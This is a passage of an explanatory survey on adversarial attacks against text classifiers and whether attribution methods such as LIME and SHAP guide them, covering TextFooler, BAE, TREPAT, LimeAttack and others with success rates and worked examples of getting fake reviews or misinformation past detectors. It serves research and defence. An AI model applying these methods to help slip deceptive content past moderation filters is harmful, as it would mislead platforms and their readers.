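# Adversarial examples in text classification: what attacks find and what explanations suggest

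## What is an adversarial text, and what does an explanation of a classifier claim?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or legitimate mail, praise or complaint, genuine review or fake. Nearly all classifiers today learn the task from labelled examples, and nearly all can be made to assign a different class by a small change of wording that preserves the meaning. Researchers call a text altered in this way an adversarial example, and the search for one an attack.

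Explanation methods are meant to show why a classifier made a particular prediction, such as labeling a review fake. Nobody can read the reason from the millions of learned numbers, called weights, in a modern classifier. The most common kind of explanation gives each word a score, called an attribution, for its contribution to the prediction. If the scores correctly mark the words a prediction depends on, they should show which words to change, both to an attacker trying to get a fake review past a filter and to a developer trying to find the filter's faults first.

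A classifier is a function $f$ that takes a text $x$ and returns one probability per class. The class with the highest probability is the prediction, and that probability is the classifier's confidence. With two classes, most classifiers first compute a raw score $s(x)$, which can be any real number, and then convert it to a probability with the logistic function, $P = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. A score of zero gives a probability of one half, and the texts with that score form the decision boundary. An edit that moves a text across this boundary changes the prediction.

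### When an edited text counts as adversarial

The idea of an adversarial example comes from image recognition. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a documentation page for an open-source attack library, gives a well-known case in which faint noise added to a photograph of a pig makes a classifier label it an airliner, although the two pictures look the same to a human. Text has no equivalent, since two texts that nobody can tell apart are the same text, so a definition of an adversarial text has to list which differences are allowed.

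*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual definition of an adversarial text. Given a model $F$ and a text $x$ that it classifies correctly, the attacker looks for an edited text $x_{adv}$ that makes a goal function $G(F, x_{adv})$ true and satisfies a list of constraints $C_1, \dots, C_n$, each a yes-or-no test comparing $x_{adv}$ with $x$. The goal is any wrong class in an untargeted attack and one particular class in a targeted attack. The constraints fall into four families, which the paper illustrates by altering Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" The version "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" breaks the constraint on meaning, "Shall I compares thee" breaks the one on grammar, and a version full of typing errors breaks the one on overlap of characters. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps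 the meaning and the grammar but breaks the fourth constraint, that the text should not make a reader suspicious.

Preserving a text's meaning usually preserves its correct label, but not for every task. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning, but could change the correct label for a classifier that separates modern from early modern English. In *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021) distinguish the model's class $f(x)$, the class a person would choose $h(x)$ and the true class $y_x$. An attack starts with an input on which all three agree and changes it so that $f(x) \neq h(x) = y_x$.

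This scheme is hard to apply to fake reviews. A review is fake because of who wrote it and why, and readers are poor judges of that. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) gave online workers a hotel-review task. Human accuracy on this task is around 60%, compared with 88% for a simple linear model and 90% for BERT, a neural language model that the researchers adapted to the task. Asking readers whether an edited review is still fake would therefore tell us very little. Arora and colleagues instead required edits to leave the described experience of the hotel unchanged, which readers can check. Changing "My husband and I" to "We" is valid, but adding "The staff was unfriendly" is not. The researchers also discarded submissions that kept less than half of the original words.

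The standard summary of an attack is its success rate. TextAttack's page gives an example for a classifier of film reviews. The classifier got 43 of 200 reviews wrong before the attack, so the attack skipped those and tried the other 157. It changed the classifier's prediction on 128 of them, a success rate of 81.5%, which left 29 of the original 200 both correctly classified and resistant to the attack. The success rate depends heavily on the constraints, and Morris and colleagues saw it fall by more than 70 percentage points when they tightened them.

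A confidence reduction is easy to confuse with an adversarial example. It is a fall in the probability of the originally predicted class, which may be too small to change the prediction. In a sample screen from the study by Arora and colleagues, changing "looked nice" to "were nice" in a hostile review lowers the confidence by 1.3 points, and the model still predicts "fake" at 96.8%. The editor learns something about the model, but the edited review is not an adversarial example because the prediction is the same.

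The other is a counterfactual edit, which shows what would have to be different for the model to answer differently. Vadillo and colleagues give the example of a rejected loan application that would succeed if the applicant had a higher income. Such an edit may change the correct label too. For *CEBaB* (2022), Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues had people rewrite restaurant reviews to change one aspect of the meal. In their toy illustration, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" deserves four stars out of five, and the version with terrible lobster deserves two, so a classifier should lower its rating. Researchers want counterfactuals to be short as well, and *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) scores them by how much of the original text survives. The length of an edit therefore can't show whether a changed prediction is a fault or a proper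 response. That can only be determined by comparing the correct labels before and after the edit.

### What the attacker can see

Attackers differ in their access to the model. Someone who holds the model's weights can compute gradients, which measure how fast the score changes as each input number changes. Someone who can see only the scores can submit texts and see how the probabilities change. An attacker who sees only labels has the hardest job, because an edit that doesn't flip the label produces no visible change. The workers in the hotel-review study saw labels and confidence values, which updated three seconds after their last keystroke.

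Explanation methods also require some access to the model, but several need only its scores. Hiding explanations from users therefore does little to keep them from a determined attacker, who can compute them by querying the model.

### A detector small enough to check by hand

Take an invented detector of fake reviews that responds to three words. It starts from a bias of −0.3 and adds 1.1 if "husband" occurs, 0.9 for "luxury" and −0.8 for "floor". Positive weights push towards "fake". For the review "My husband and I had a luxury room on the top floor", which is in fact fake, the score is −0.3 + 1.1 + 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.9, and the probability of "fake" is 0.71. Deleting one word at a time gives:

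| Word deleted | Score | P(fake) | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.9 | 0.71 | fake |
| husband | −0.2 | 0.45 | genuine |
| luxury | 0.0 | 0.50 | on the boundary |
| floor | 1.7 | 0.85 | fake |

The weight of "husband" is 1.1, so deleting the word lowers the score by exactly that amount, which is enough to cross zero. Changing "My husband and I" to "We" deletes it without changing what the review says about the hotel, so the edited review is a valid adversarial example. For a linear model, the list of coefficients is a complete explanation because it covers every word the model responds to, including words absent from this review.

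### How the methods score a word

A neural network has no such list. Its response to "husband" may depend on every other word in the review, so a method has to construct a score for each word. Many do this by replacing the model, for one text, with a sum. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write it as

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if word $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent, $\phi_0$ is the output when nothing is present, and $\phi_i$ is the attribution of word $i$. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), the paper that introduced the SHAP method described below, treats an explanation as a model in its own right, and this sum is that model.

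Leave-one-out saliency is the most direct way to get a score. Delete word $i$, run the classifier again, and take the difference:

$$\phi_i = s(x) - s(x_{\setminus i})$$

*Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) uses a variant that measures the relative change in the log-probability of the correct label. Some of the scores are negative, which means the classifier gives the correct label a higher probability without the word. For example, "bonehead" has a negative score in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer".

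Gradient saliency avoids the deletions. A neural network turns each word into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the gradient gives the slope of the score along each of them. Multiplying slope by input value gives

$$\phi_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}$$

summed over the numbers that make up the word. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, present this as the natural analogue of inspecting coefficient times feature value in a linear model. They also point out that the slope can be zero at the input even though the input matters. Their own method, integrated gradients, adds up slopes along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input:

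$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial s(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

For text, the suggested baseline is an all-zero embedding. The attributions sum to the difference between the classifier's output for the text and its output for the baseline, a property called completeness. In practice, approximating the integral takes between 20 and 300 gradient computations.

LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, needs only the model's outputs. It produces many copies of the text with random words removed, records the probability for each copy, and fits a linear model $g$ to the results by minimising

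$$\sum_z \pi_x(z) \, \big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

Here $z$ is a copy, $z'$ is its list of present and absent words, and $\pi_x(z)$ is a weight that shrinks as the copy gets less similar to the original. A cap on the number of words keeps the result readable. The fitted coefficients are the attributions.

SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the words in the set $S$ are present. With $d$ words in all, the Shapley value of word $i$ is

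$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|! \, (d-|S|-1)!}{d!} \, \big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The Shapley value of word $i$ is the average change in the classifier's output when word $i$ is added, taken over all orders of adding the words one at a time. An exact calculation needs $2^d$ evaluations for $d$ words, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible beyond about twenty features. The common approximation, KernelSHAP, samples sets of words and needs no access to the classifier's weights.

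If "absent" means deleted, all these methods return 1.1, 0.9 and −0.8 for the three-word detector's raw score (LIME does so if its fit includes a constant term and can use three words). This agreement depends on that meaning of "absent". If the reference is a review that already contains "husband", integrated gradients gives the word zero because it is the same in both texts. *The Explanation Game* (2019) mentions the empty string as a possible reference for sentiment classification, which is also a choice. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of such assumptions, and they want authors to report them along with the scores.

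The explanations discussed since the linear coefficients are all local, meaning that each concerns one prediction on one text. Global explanations describe what a model tends to rely on across many texts. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a feature can matter globally but not locally, or vice versa. The global explanation that matters most for attacks is a list of cue words. To get one, Arora and colleagues collected 13,700 extra hotel reviews, had BERT label them, and trained a linear "student" model to reproduce the labels. The student matched BERT on 88.2% of the reviews. The global cue words are the 20 words the student weights most heavily for each class.

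### Faithful and merely plausible

A list of highlighted words can look convincing even when it misrepresents what the model relied on. Someone shown the toy review might well accept "luxury" as the main reason for suspicion, since a paid reviewer would gush, but the detector gives more weight to "husband". Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its prediction. They argue that human judgement can measure only plausibility.

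An explanation can be useful without being faithful, as their thought experiment shows. Suppose a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when content words are highlighted, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

A researcher can treat the highlights as claims and test them by erasing words. Erasing the words with the highest scores should change the prediction, and erasing those with the lowest scores should not. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail on some input, because an explanation is an approximation and loses information. They would rather measure how faithful a method is, and on which texts, than declare it faithful or not.

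### The gap between expected and measured effects

For attacks and for debugging, the relevant claim is about edits. An explanation leads its reader to expect that changing $x$ into $x'$ will change the output by some amount $\hat\Delta$. Running the classifier on both texts gives the actual change, $\Delta = f(x') - f(x)$. The gap is the difference:

$$\text{gap} = \hat\Delta - \Delta$$

The same definition works for raw scores. Deleting "husband" from the toy review has an expected and measured effect of −1.1 on the score, so the gap is zero. The same detector does have a gap when the effect is measured on the probability. The gradient of the probability implies a fall of about 23 percentage points, but the measured fall is 26 because the logistic function is curved.

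Substitution widens the gap between what the highlights show and what an edit does. Highlights that are correct about every word in the original review can still mislead an attacker, because they don't show the weight of a new word. Suppose that "we", which does not occur in the review, had a weight of +0.6. Changing "My husband and I" to "We" would then lower the score by only 0.5, to 0.4, and the classifier would still label the review fake, with a probability of 0.60.

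The University of Washington's *LIME* page describes a small test of this kind on a real classifier, which sorts newsgroup posts into atheism and Christianity. The classifier gave one post a 0.57 probability of "atheism", and LIME assigned weights of 0.14 and 0.12 to "Host" and "NNTP", two words left over from the message header. Removing both words should lower the probability to 0.31, and the measured value was close to that. This is an easy test for LIME, though, because LIME fits its weights to copies of the text with words removed, and the test also removes words.

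Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define an explanation's infidelity as the squared gap between the change in output it predicts and the actual change, averaged over a chosen distribution of changes to the input. They prove that several familiar methods each minimise infidelity for one particular kind of change. The gradient does so for vanishingly small changes, leave-one-out for the removal of single features, and Shapley values for a specific mix of larger removals. Attackers usually paraphrase the text, which is a different kind of change from all of these.

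Abraham and colleagues used human rewrites of restaurant reviews to test how well explanation methods predict changes in a model's output. Their data contain 2,299 original reviews and 15,089 texts in total, including the rewrites. For each rewrite, they compared the actual change in output with the change a method predicted from the altered aspect, such as food or service. Most methods did no better than a crude baseline, which looked up some other review with the same aspect ratings and used its output. A successor, *LIBERTy* (2026), replaces the hand-written edits with texts generated from an explicit causal model, so the reference effects need no human annotation.

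The latest version of the test covers large language models answering ordinary prompts. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) turn explanations into claims that a specific edit to the prompt would change how often some behaviour occurs. They count a claim as true if the measured rate moves by at least 50 percentage points and as false if it moves by 15 or less. In one case, the model Gemma misdescribed the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" cut that to 1 of 30. Repetition is necessary because a language model's answers vary between runs. A classifier normally returns the same probabilities every time, so once it has scored the original text, measuring the effect of an edit takes one more query.

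## How do automated attacks choose which words to change?

An attacker can check whether an edit flips the label with one query, but there are far too many possible edits to try them all. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, count $(T+1)^W - 1$ altered versions of a text with $W$ words and $T$ possible substitutes for each. Eight replaceable words with 50 substitutes each give about 46 trillion versions. An attack therefore needs a rule for choosing which words to try changing first, and the most common rule is an explanation method.

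### TextFooler on one sentence

The standard example of a word-level attack is TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*. The attacker sees the classifier's probabilities but not its weights. One sentence they attacked comes from a film review: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." The classifier correctly labels it negative.

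TextFooler first scores each word by leave-one-out saliency, which is how much the probability of the correct label falls when the word is deleted. If the deletion flips the prediction, the attack also adds the rise in the new label's probability to the score. It then sorts the words by score and drops stop words such as "the" and "when", because replacing them tends to make the sentence ungrammatical.

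Next, the attack takes the top-ranked word and looks up as many as 50 neighbours in a set of word embeddings designed to place synonyms close together. It discards candidates that have a different part of speech or that change the sentence too much according to the Universal Sentence Encoder, a separate network that turns sentences into vectors for comparison. The classifier then scores the sentence with each remaining candidate. If any candidates flip the label, the attack keeps the one that leaves the sentence most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that lowers the classifier's confidence the most and moves on to the next word.

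The table applies this procedure to the example. The three replacements come from TextFooler, but the order, the probabilities and the row for "estranged" are invented. That row shows what happens when no candidate helps. The probability of "negative" starts at 0.90.

| Word, in order of importance | Fall in P(negative) when deleted | Replacement kept | P(negative) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| contrived | 0.28 | engineered | 0.71 |
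| estranged | 0.20 | none | 0.71 |
| totally | 0.16 | fully | 0.58 |
| situations | 0.09 | circumstances | 0.46 (label flips) |

The ranking only sets the order of the search. TextFooler measures the effect of every replacement directly, so a word can rank high and still be useless to the attacker, as "estranged" is here.

Against BERT, the attack cut accuracy on short film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%. It changed about 17% of the words and needed 166 queries per review. Longer texts need a smaller share of changed words but many more queries. The attack needed 1,134 for film reviews averaging 215 words and 4,403 for news articles averaging 885. The task for the news articles was to detect fake news, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 19.3%. Jin and colleagues found it easy to make real news look fake but much harder to make fake news look real, which is presumably what an attacker would want.

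The filters let some bad substitutions through. "Show" and "testify" are synonyms in one sense, so TextFooler produced "One man testify the ransom money to the other". The filters still restrain the attack somewhat, since BERT's accuracy on the short reviews fell further, to 6.2%, without the check on sentence similarity.

### Other ways to search

HotFlip, an attack from 2017, requires the classifier's weights. It uses the gradient to estimate what a swap would do before running it. If a word with embedding $e_a$ gives way to one with embedding $e_b$, the classifier's loss, a measure of its error on the correct label, changes by roughly

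$$(e_b - e_a) \cdot \nabla_{e_a} L$$

One backward pass through the network therefore estimates the effect of every swap at every position. These estimates are reliable only for tiny changes, though, and replacing a word is a larger change.

The genetic attack of 2018 changes words without ranking them first. The version that Yoo and colleagues tested keeps a population of 60 altered texts. In each round, it replaces a random word in each text with the best available substitute, then combines pairs of texts, favouring those that have lowered the classifier's confidence most. SememePSO, from 2020, also keeps a population, but it makes each text more like its own best earlier version and the best version found by any member. Its substitutes come from HowNet, a database that describes words by their smallest units of meaning, called sememes.

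BAE, also from 2020, instead masks a word and has BERT fill the gap, so the replacement suits the context but is not necessarily a synonym. In one example from *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026), BAE changed "sorrow" to "humor" and "tears" to "greed".

The published success rates of these attacks are hard to compare because most papers changed the search method and the permitted edits at the same time. Yoo and colleagues held the permitted edits constant. On Yelp reviews with HowNet substitutes, the particle swarm behind SememePSO flipped 96.6% of BERT's predictions, using an average of 62,346 queries. Ranking words by deletion flipped 91.9% with an average of 364 queries. A plain beam search, which keeps the eight best partial edits at each step instead of one, did better than the genetic algorithm.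 The genetic algorithm used more queries in 11 of 15 comparisons and had a higher success rate in only one.

Singh and colleagues returned to genetic search in 2026 with an attack called GAversary. It picks words at random, blanks each one out, and uses up to four words on either side to find words whose embeddings would fit the gap. It then keeps the one that changes the prediction most. On film reviews, GAversary lowered BERT's accuracy from 84.2% to 19.5% with 133 queries per review, while BAE lowered it to 36.5% with 63. On news topics the drop was smaller, from 95.1% to 73.2% with 218 queries, while BAE lowered accuracy to 81.6%.

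It's hard to credit the genetic search with this lead, because GAversary has no constraint on part of speech or similarity, and on film reviews it changed 21% of the words while BAE changed 14%. Yoo and colleagues had warned six years earlier against confusing the effect of a search method with the effect of looser constraints. TextFooler, which Singh and colleagues left out of their comparison, had cut BERT's accuracy further on the same two datasets, to 11.5% and 12.5%, although the two papers' set-ups differ in other ways.

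### What the ranking is worth

TextFooler uses saliency scores, which no person sees, to choose which words to change first, as a human attacker would use highlighted words. Replacing this ranking with a random order therefore measures how much the explanation helps an attacker.

Jin and colleagues compared attacks on BERT that changed words in random order with attacks that first ranked the words by importance. On short film reviews, the random attack reduced accuracy only to 68.3%, while the ranked attack reduced it to 11.5%. On news topics, the figures were 80.8% and 12.5%. However, the comparison held the share of changed words fixed, so the random attack had to stop after changing about 17% of the words in a film review, whether or not it had reached the important ones.

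Yoo and colleagues let the random attack continue until it flipped the label or had tried every word. Much of the advantage then disappears, as their results for BERT on Yelp reviews show:

| Source of substitutes | Success rate, ranked / random | Queries, ranked / random | Words changed, ranked / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 33.7% / 29.9% | 189 / 61 | 6.9% / 8.2% |
| HowNet | 91.9% / 72.3% | 364 / 279 | 5.1% / 7.5% |
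| WordNet (a dictionary of synonyms) | 54.3% / 53.9% | 238 / 118 | 9.4% / 11.2% |

So the explanation mostly reduces the number of edits. It is useful to an attacker who wants to leave the text nearly intact, but one who only wants to change the classifier's prediction often does about as well without it. HowNet is the exception, with a gap of nearly 20 points, possibly because the altered text must stay within a fixed similarity of the original, and changing words in random order uses up some of the allowed difference on words that don't matter to the prediction.

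An attack that ranks words using a misleading explanation can do worse than one that tries them in random order. Yoo and colleagues also ranked words by gradient and attacked a BERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. With substitutes from HowNet, the attack flipped 68.4% of the predictions using the gradient ranking and 82.6% using random order.

A method called PWWS scores each word by multiplying the effect of removing it by the largest gain from any available substitute, so the score accounts for the edit the attacker will make. On Yelp reviews with HowNet substitutes, it had a success rate of 95.1%, compared with 91.9% for plain deletion, but it needed 1,300 queries instead of 364 because it has to try a word's substitutes to score it.

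### When the attacker has only 50 queries

An attacker on a social media platform can't submit the same post four thousand times. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024; EMNLP conference, 2025) cites estimates of 10 to 100 submissions a day and allows its attacker 50 queries per text.

The TREPAT attack, which has no ranking step, splits the text into fragments, uses a language model to rephrase each one in a more formal or less formal style, and breaks each rephrasing into separate small changes. From a sentence about food prices, for example, it extracts the changes from "rise of" to "surge in", "is resulting in" to "has caused", and "discontent" to "unease". It then tries the changes individually and in combination, always continuing from the five versions that have lowered the classifier's confidence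 most.

For comparison, they ran BERT-Attack, which ranks words by how much deleting each one changes the classifier's output and uses BERT to propose substitutes, and a variant that takes words in random order. The table gives the share of predictions each attack flipped when the classifier was BERT.

| Text | Average length in words | BERT-Attack, ranked | BERT-Attack, random order | TREPAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
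| Sentences with or without propaganda | 24 | 34.6% | 34.6% | 38.7% |
| Claims with evidence | 41 | 30.9% | 16.8% | 44.4% |
| Twitter threads | 320 | 5.3% | 6.3% | 14.2% |
| News articles | 709 | 0% | 11.0% | 18.5% |

On news articles, the ranked attack used all 50 queries on deletions, so it never replaced a word. On claims, the ranking takes about 41 of the 50 queries, leaving only about nine for replacements, yet the success rate is still almost double that of the random order. This is better evidence that ranking helps than the test by Jin and colleagues, because both attacks here had the same query budget and no restrictions on how to use it.

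TREPAT averaged between 28 and 45 queries per text. A cruder version that submits whole rephrasings changed the classifier's label for 30% of the news articles and 64% of the claims, though its edits departed further from the original wording. With 250 queries, attacks designed for unlimited access began to gain an advantage.

All these attacks assume that the attacker can see the probability the classifier assigns. A real platform would usually show only whether it accepted the post. Przybyła and colleagues say they kept access to the probability partly to make the tool useful to the services that run such filters and not to people attacking them.

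### Attacks that start from an explicit explanation

An attacker who sees only labels can't rank words by deleting them one at a time, because deleting one word rarely changes the label. *LimeAttack* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) instead ranks words with LIME, which removes several at a time.

The three-word detector of fake reviews shows why this can work. If we give it a fourth word, "amazing", with a weight of 1.0, and add that word to the review about the luxury room, the score rises from 0.9 to 1.9. No single deletion brings the score below zero, but removing "husband" and "luxury" lowers it to −0.1, and removing "husband" and "amazing" lowers it to −0.2, so both versions get the label "genuine". Removing "luxury" and "amazing" lowers the score only to zero, which doesn't change the label. Someone who sees only the labels can therefore work out that "husband" matters most.

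LimeAttack makes as many masked copies as the text has words, fits the linear model to the labels the classifier returns for them, and replaces words with synonyms in the order given by the model's weights. Zhu and colleagues report that it succeeds more often under small query budgets than four earlier attacks that also use only labels. LIME's contribution to this improvement is unclear because the earlier attacks also search differently. They replace words at random until the label flips, then try to bring the text closer to the original, while LimeAttack starts from the original text.

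The same paper also tested LIME in attacks that can see probabilities and found no significant advantage over deletion. With few queries, more elaborate explanations (SHAP and decision trees) did no better than the linear model. An explicit explanation therefore seems to help an algorithm mainly when deletion is unavailable.

Chiramal and Soh (2025), in *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI*, use LIME to find the most influential word, replace it with synonyms from WordNet, and test the results on several stand-in models before attacking the real target. PWWS needs only the model's probabilities, though the paper says it requires gradients and presents LIME as a way to avoid them. Most of their evidence comes from a few sentences. They generated 12 variants of "possibility of bankruptcy. lack of assurance. Poor stability.", including one that only changes "Poor" to "poor".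 Of the 12, 91% fooled BERT, 8% fooled a related model called RoBERTa, and none fooled a third, DistilBERT.

They give no success rate over a whole dataset and no comparison with an attack that lacks LIME, so their results can't show how much LIME's explanations helped. Their hope that such edits will work on other models also looks optimistic. When Jin and colleagues tested two other classifiers on film reviews that had fooled BERT, the classifiers still got about 85% right.

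*NaturalAdversaries* (Gabriel, Palangi and Choi, 2022) uses explanations to write new texts. LIME or integrated gradients picks out the influential words in existing examples, and a small version of the language model GPT-2 learns to write a text from such words and a label. To attack a classifier, the researchers give GPT-2 the words with the opposite label. In hate-speech detection, 30% of the texts based on LIME and 21% of those based on integrated gradients fooled the classifier, compared with 69% for TextFooler. On judging whether one sentence follows from another, the rates were 31% for LIME, 27% for integrated gradients and 57% for TextFooler. However, human raters found the new method's texts more natural. These texts aren't adversarial examples in the sense used so far, because there is no original text whose label must stay the same.

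### Why altered words and highlighted words overlap

Checking whether an explanation highlights the words that an attack changed is a circular test for most attacks. TextFooler, for example, changes words that score high on leave-one-out saliency, so any other method that agrees even roughly with leave-one-out will highlight the same words. The overlap shows that the two importance scores are similar, but it is little evidence that either would have found the classifier's weak points.

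*Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) describes a detector of adversarial texts. GPS ranks the words of a text by importance, for instance by gradient, and masks the top 20 one at a time. After each masking, it measures how much the classifier's internal representation of the text changes. A small neural network then uses the importance scores and these changes to classify the text as adversarial or not. With gradient ranking, its accuracy ranged from 75.5% to 96.8% over 18 combinations of dataset, attack and classifier.

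The gradient ranking was also good at finding the altered words. On Yelp reviews with up to six changes, its top 20 words included more than 80% of the altered ones. An importance score should be expected to find these words because of how they were selected. All three attacks in the study (TextFooler, BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug) choose words by importance and then prefer the replacement with the largest effect on the prediction, and Tuck and Verma kept only the attempts that succeeded.

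Tuck and Verma's own control supports a more modest reading. Masking the words with the highest gradients moved the representation 1.93 times as far in adversarial texts as in ordinary ones, and masking random words moved it 1.88 times as far. They conclude that instability is a property of adversarial examples and doesn't depend on a particular importance score. In short texts, 20 random words will include many of the important ones, but that can't explain the result in reviews of several hundred words.

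The ranking still helps, since the detector was less accurate in every combination when it chose words at random, with accuracy between 60.6% and 93.6%. Whether this would hold for attacks that ignore importance is an open question, which could be tested with GAversary and the random-order version of BERT-Attack.

The random-order experiments avoid the circularity because they compare how often edits flip predictions, instead of where the edits occur. If changing highlighted words flips more predictions than changing the same number of other words, the highlights are informative, regardless of which words the attack would otherwise have picked.

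### Larger models and adversarial training

BERT resists these attacks better than earlier, smaller networks. Yoo and colleagues used deletion ranking and substitutes from word embeddings to flip 33.7% of BERT's predictions on Yelp reviews, compared with 49.1% for an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text word by word.

Size helps much less consistently in models larger than BERT. Przybyła and colleagues also attacked classifiers built on Google's Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion parameters, compared with 110 million for the BERT model in Jin and colleagues' study. TREPAT flipped fewer of the larger Gemma's predictions than BERT's on news articles (12.8% compared with 18.5%) and on claims with evidence (34.1% compared with 44.4%), but more on Twitter threads (18.3% compared with 14.2%). On propaganda the two were nearly level, and the smaller Gemma was the easiest of the three to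 fool, with 49.3% of its predictions flipped.

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) tests the question more systematically, with classifiers of many sizes from two model families, Pythia and Qwen2.5. The attack was GCG, which uses gradients to search for a string of tokens that changes the output. Larger models were not reliably more robust. Size made no difference on one task, WordLength, and in general it mattered less for Qwen2.5 than for the older Pythia. The number of flipped predictions rose smoothly and predictably with the amount of computation the attacker used, across models, sizes and attacks.

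Adversarial training, which adds attacked texts with their correct labels to the training data, helps somewhat. When Jin and colleagues retrained BERT this way, its accuracy on film reviews under attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7%, and TextFooler had to change 21% of the words instead of 17%. This improvement is small, given that the model was trained on the same attack it was tested against. According to *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, larger models need fewer attacked examples to become more robust, even when they were no harder to fool before adversarial training.

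## How many reported flips keep the meaning of the text?

An attack's success rate counts every flipped prediction, even if the attack also changed the text's meaning. In an example from Morris and colleagues, TextFooler changed the description of a film from "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's prediction changed from positive to negative, and a human reader might also judge the new version negative.

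According to *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020), no edit to a text is truly invisible, so attackers try to make the edited text either look almost the same as the original, as with a misspelling, or mean the same, as with a synonym.

The four constraints on meaning, grammar, overlap and suspicion don't all apply to every attacker. Morris and colleagues give the example of a plagiarist, who needs correct grammar to get a paper past a checker. A limit on how many characters change suits an attacker willing to misspell words. Suspicion depends on the setting, since a sentence that looks normal in a small child's homework may look odd in an academic paper. It doesn't matter for a pirated PDF, because the people who download it know that someone has altered it and don't care.

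### What stricter filters leave

Morris and colleagues tested whether TextFooler and the 2018 genetic attack meet their intended constraints. They asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the edits preserved the meaning, and set the pass mark at 4 ("agree"). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. Earlier studies had often asked instead whether the original and edited texts were similar, but texts that differ in a single word can look similar and mean different things.

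A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. Some were errors that people rarely make, such as "a grates, lanky flick". Judges asked to tell TextFooler's versions of short film reviews from real ones were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The researchers then kept TextFooler's search and tightened its filters. TextFooler accepts a substitute if the cosine similarity between the two words' embeddings is at least 0.5, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The stricter version, TFAdjusted, requires 0.9 for the words and 0.98 for the whole text, and it rejects any edit that adds a grammatical error. Against BERT, the two versions compare as follows:

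| Texts | Success rate, TextFooler | Success rate, TFAdjusted | Meaning preserved (1–5), before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 / 4.06 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 / 3.94 |
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 / 4.18 |

The success rate fell from about 95% to 7.2% and 14.8% on two tasks of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The limit on word similarity accounts for most of the drop. Without it, the success rate on Yelp reviews rises back to 74.6%, while removing the grammar check raises it by only half a point.

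An automatic filter also rejects good edits, so these low rates are not the share of TextFooler's flips that were valid. Scores from the network that TextFooler uses to compare sentences have a correlation of 0.78 with human similarity ratings on a standard benchmark, so a strict cut-off on such a score will exclude some good paraphrases. Bad edits can also get through, since the filter is a model that an attack might fool. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* points out that earlier evaluations had not tried attacking the constraints directly.

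The experiment shows that synonym swaps rarely fool BERT when they have to meet a high standard, but some still do. For example, changing "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" flips the prediction from negative to positive.

### Does the correct label survive?

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) measured this more directly in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* by showing successful attacks to 378 people. The attacks used nine word-level methods against DistilBERT, on film and service reviews of up to 50 words. Participants first saw five attacked and five unaltered texts in random order, judged whether each was positive or negative, and said whether they thought a computer had altered it.

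Participants gave the original label to 71.9% of the attacked texts, compared with 88.8% of the unaltered ones. The attacks differed widely, as a selection shows:

| Attack | Readers gave the original label | Readers suspected a computer |
|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| SememePSO | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| Genetic attack (a faster version) | 84.2% | 46.5% |
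| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% |
| Unaltered texts | 88.8% | 21.4% |

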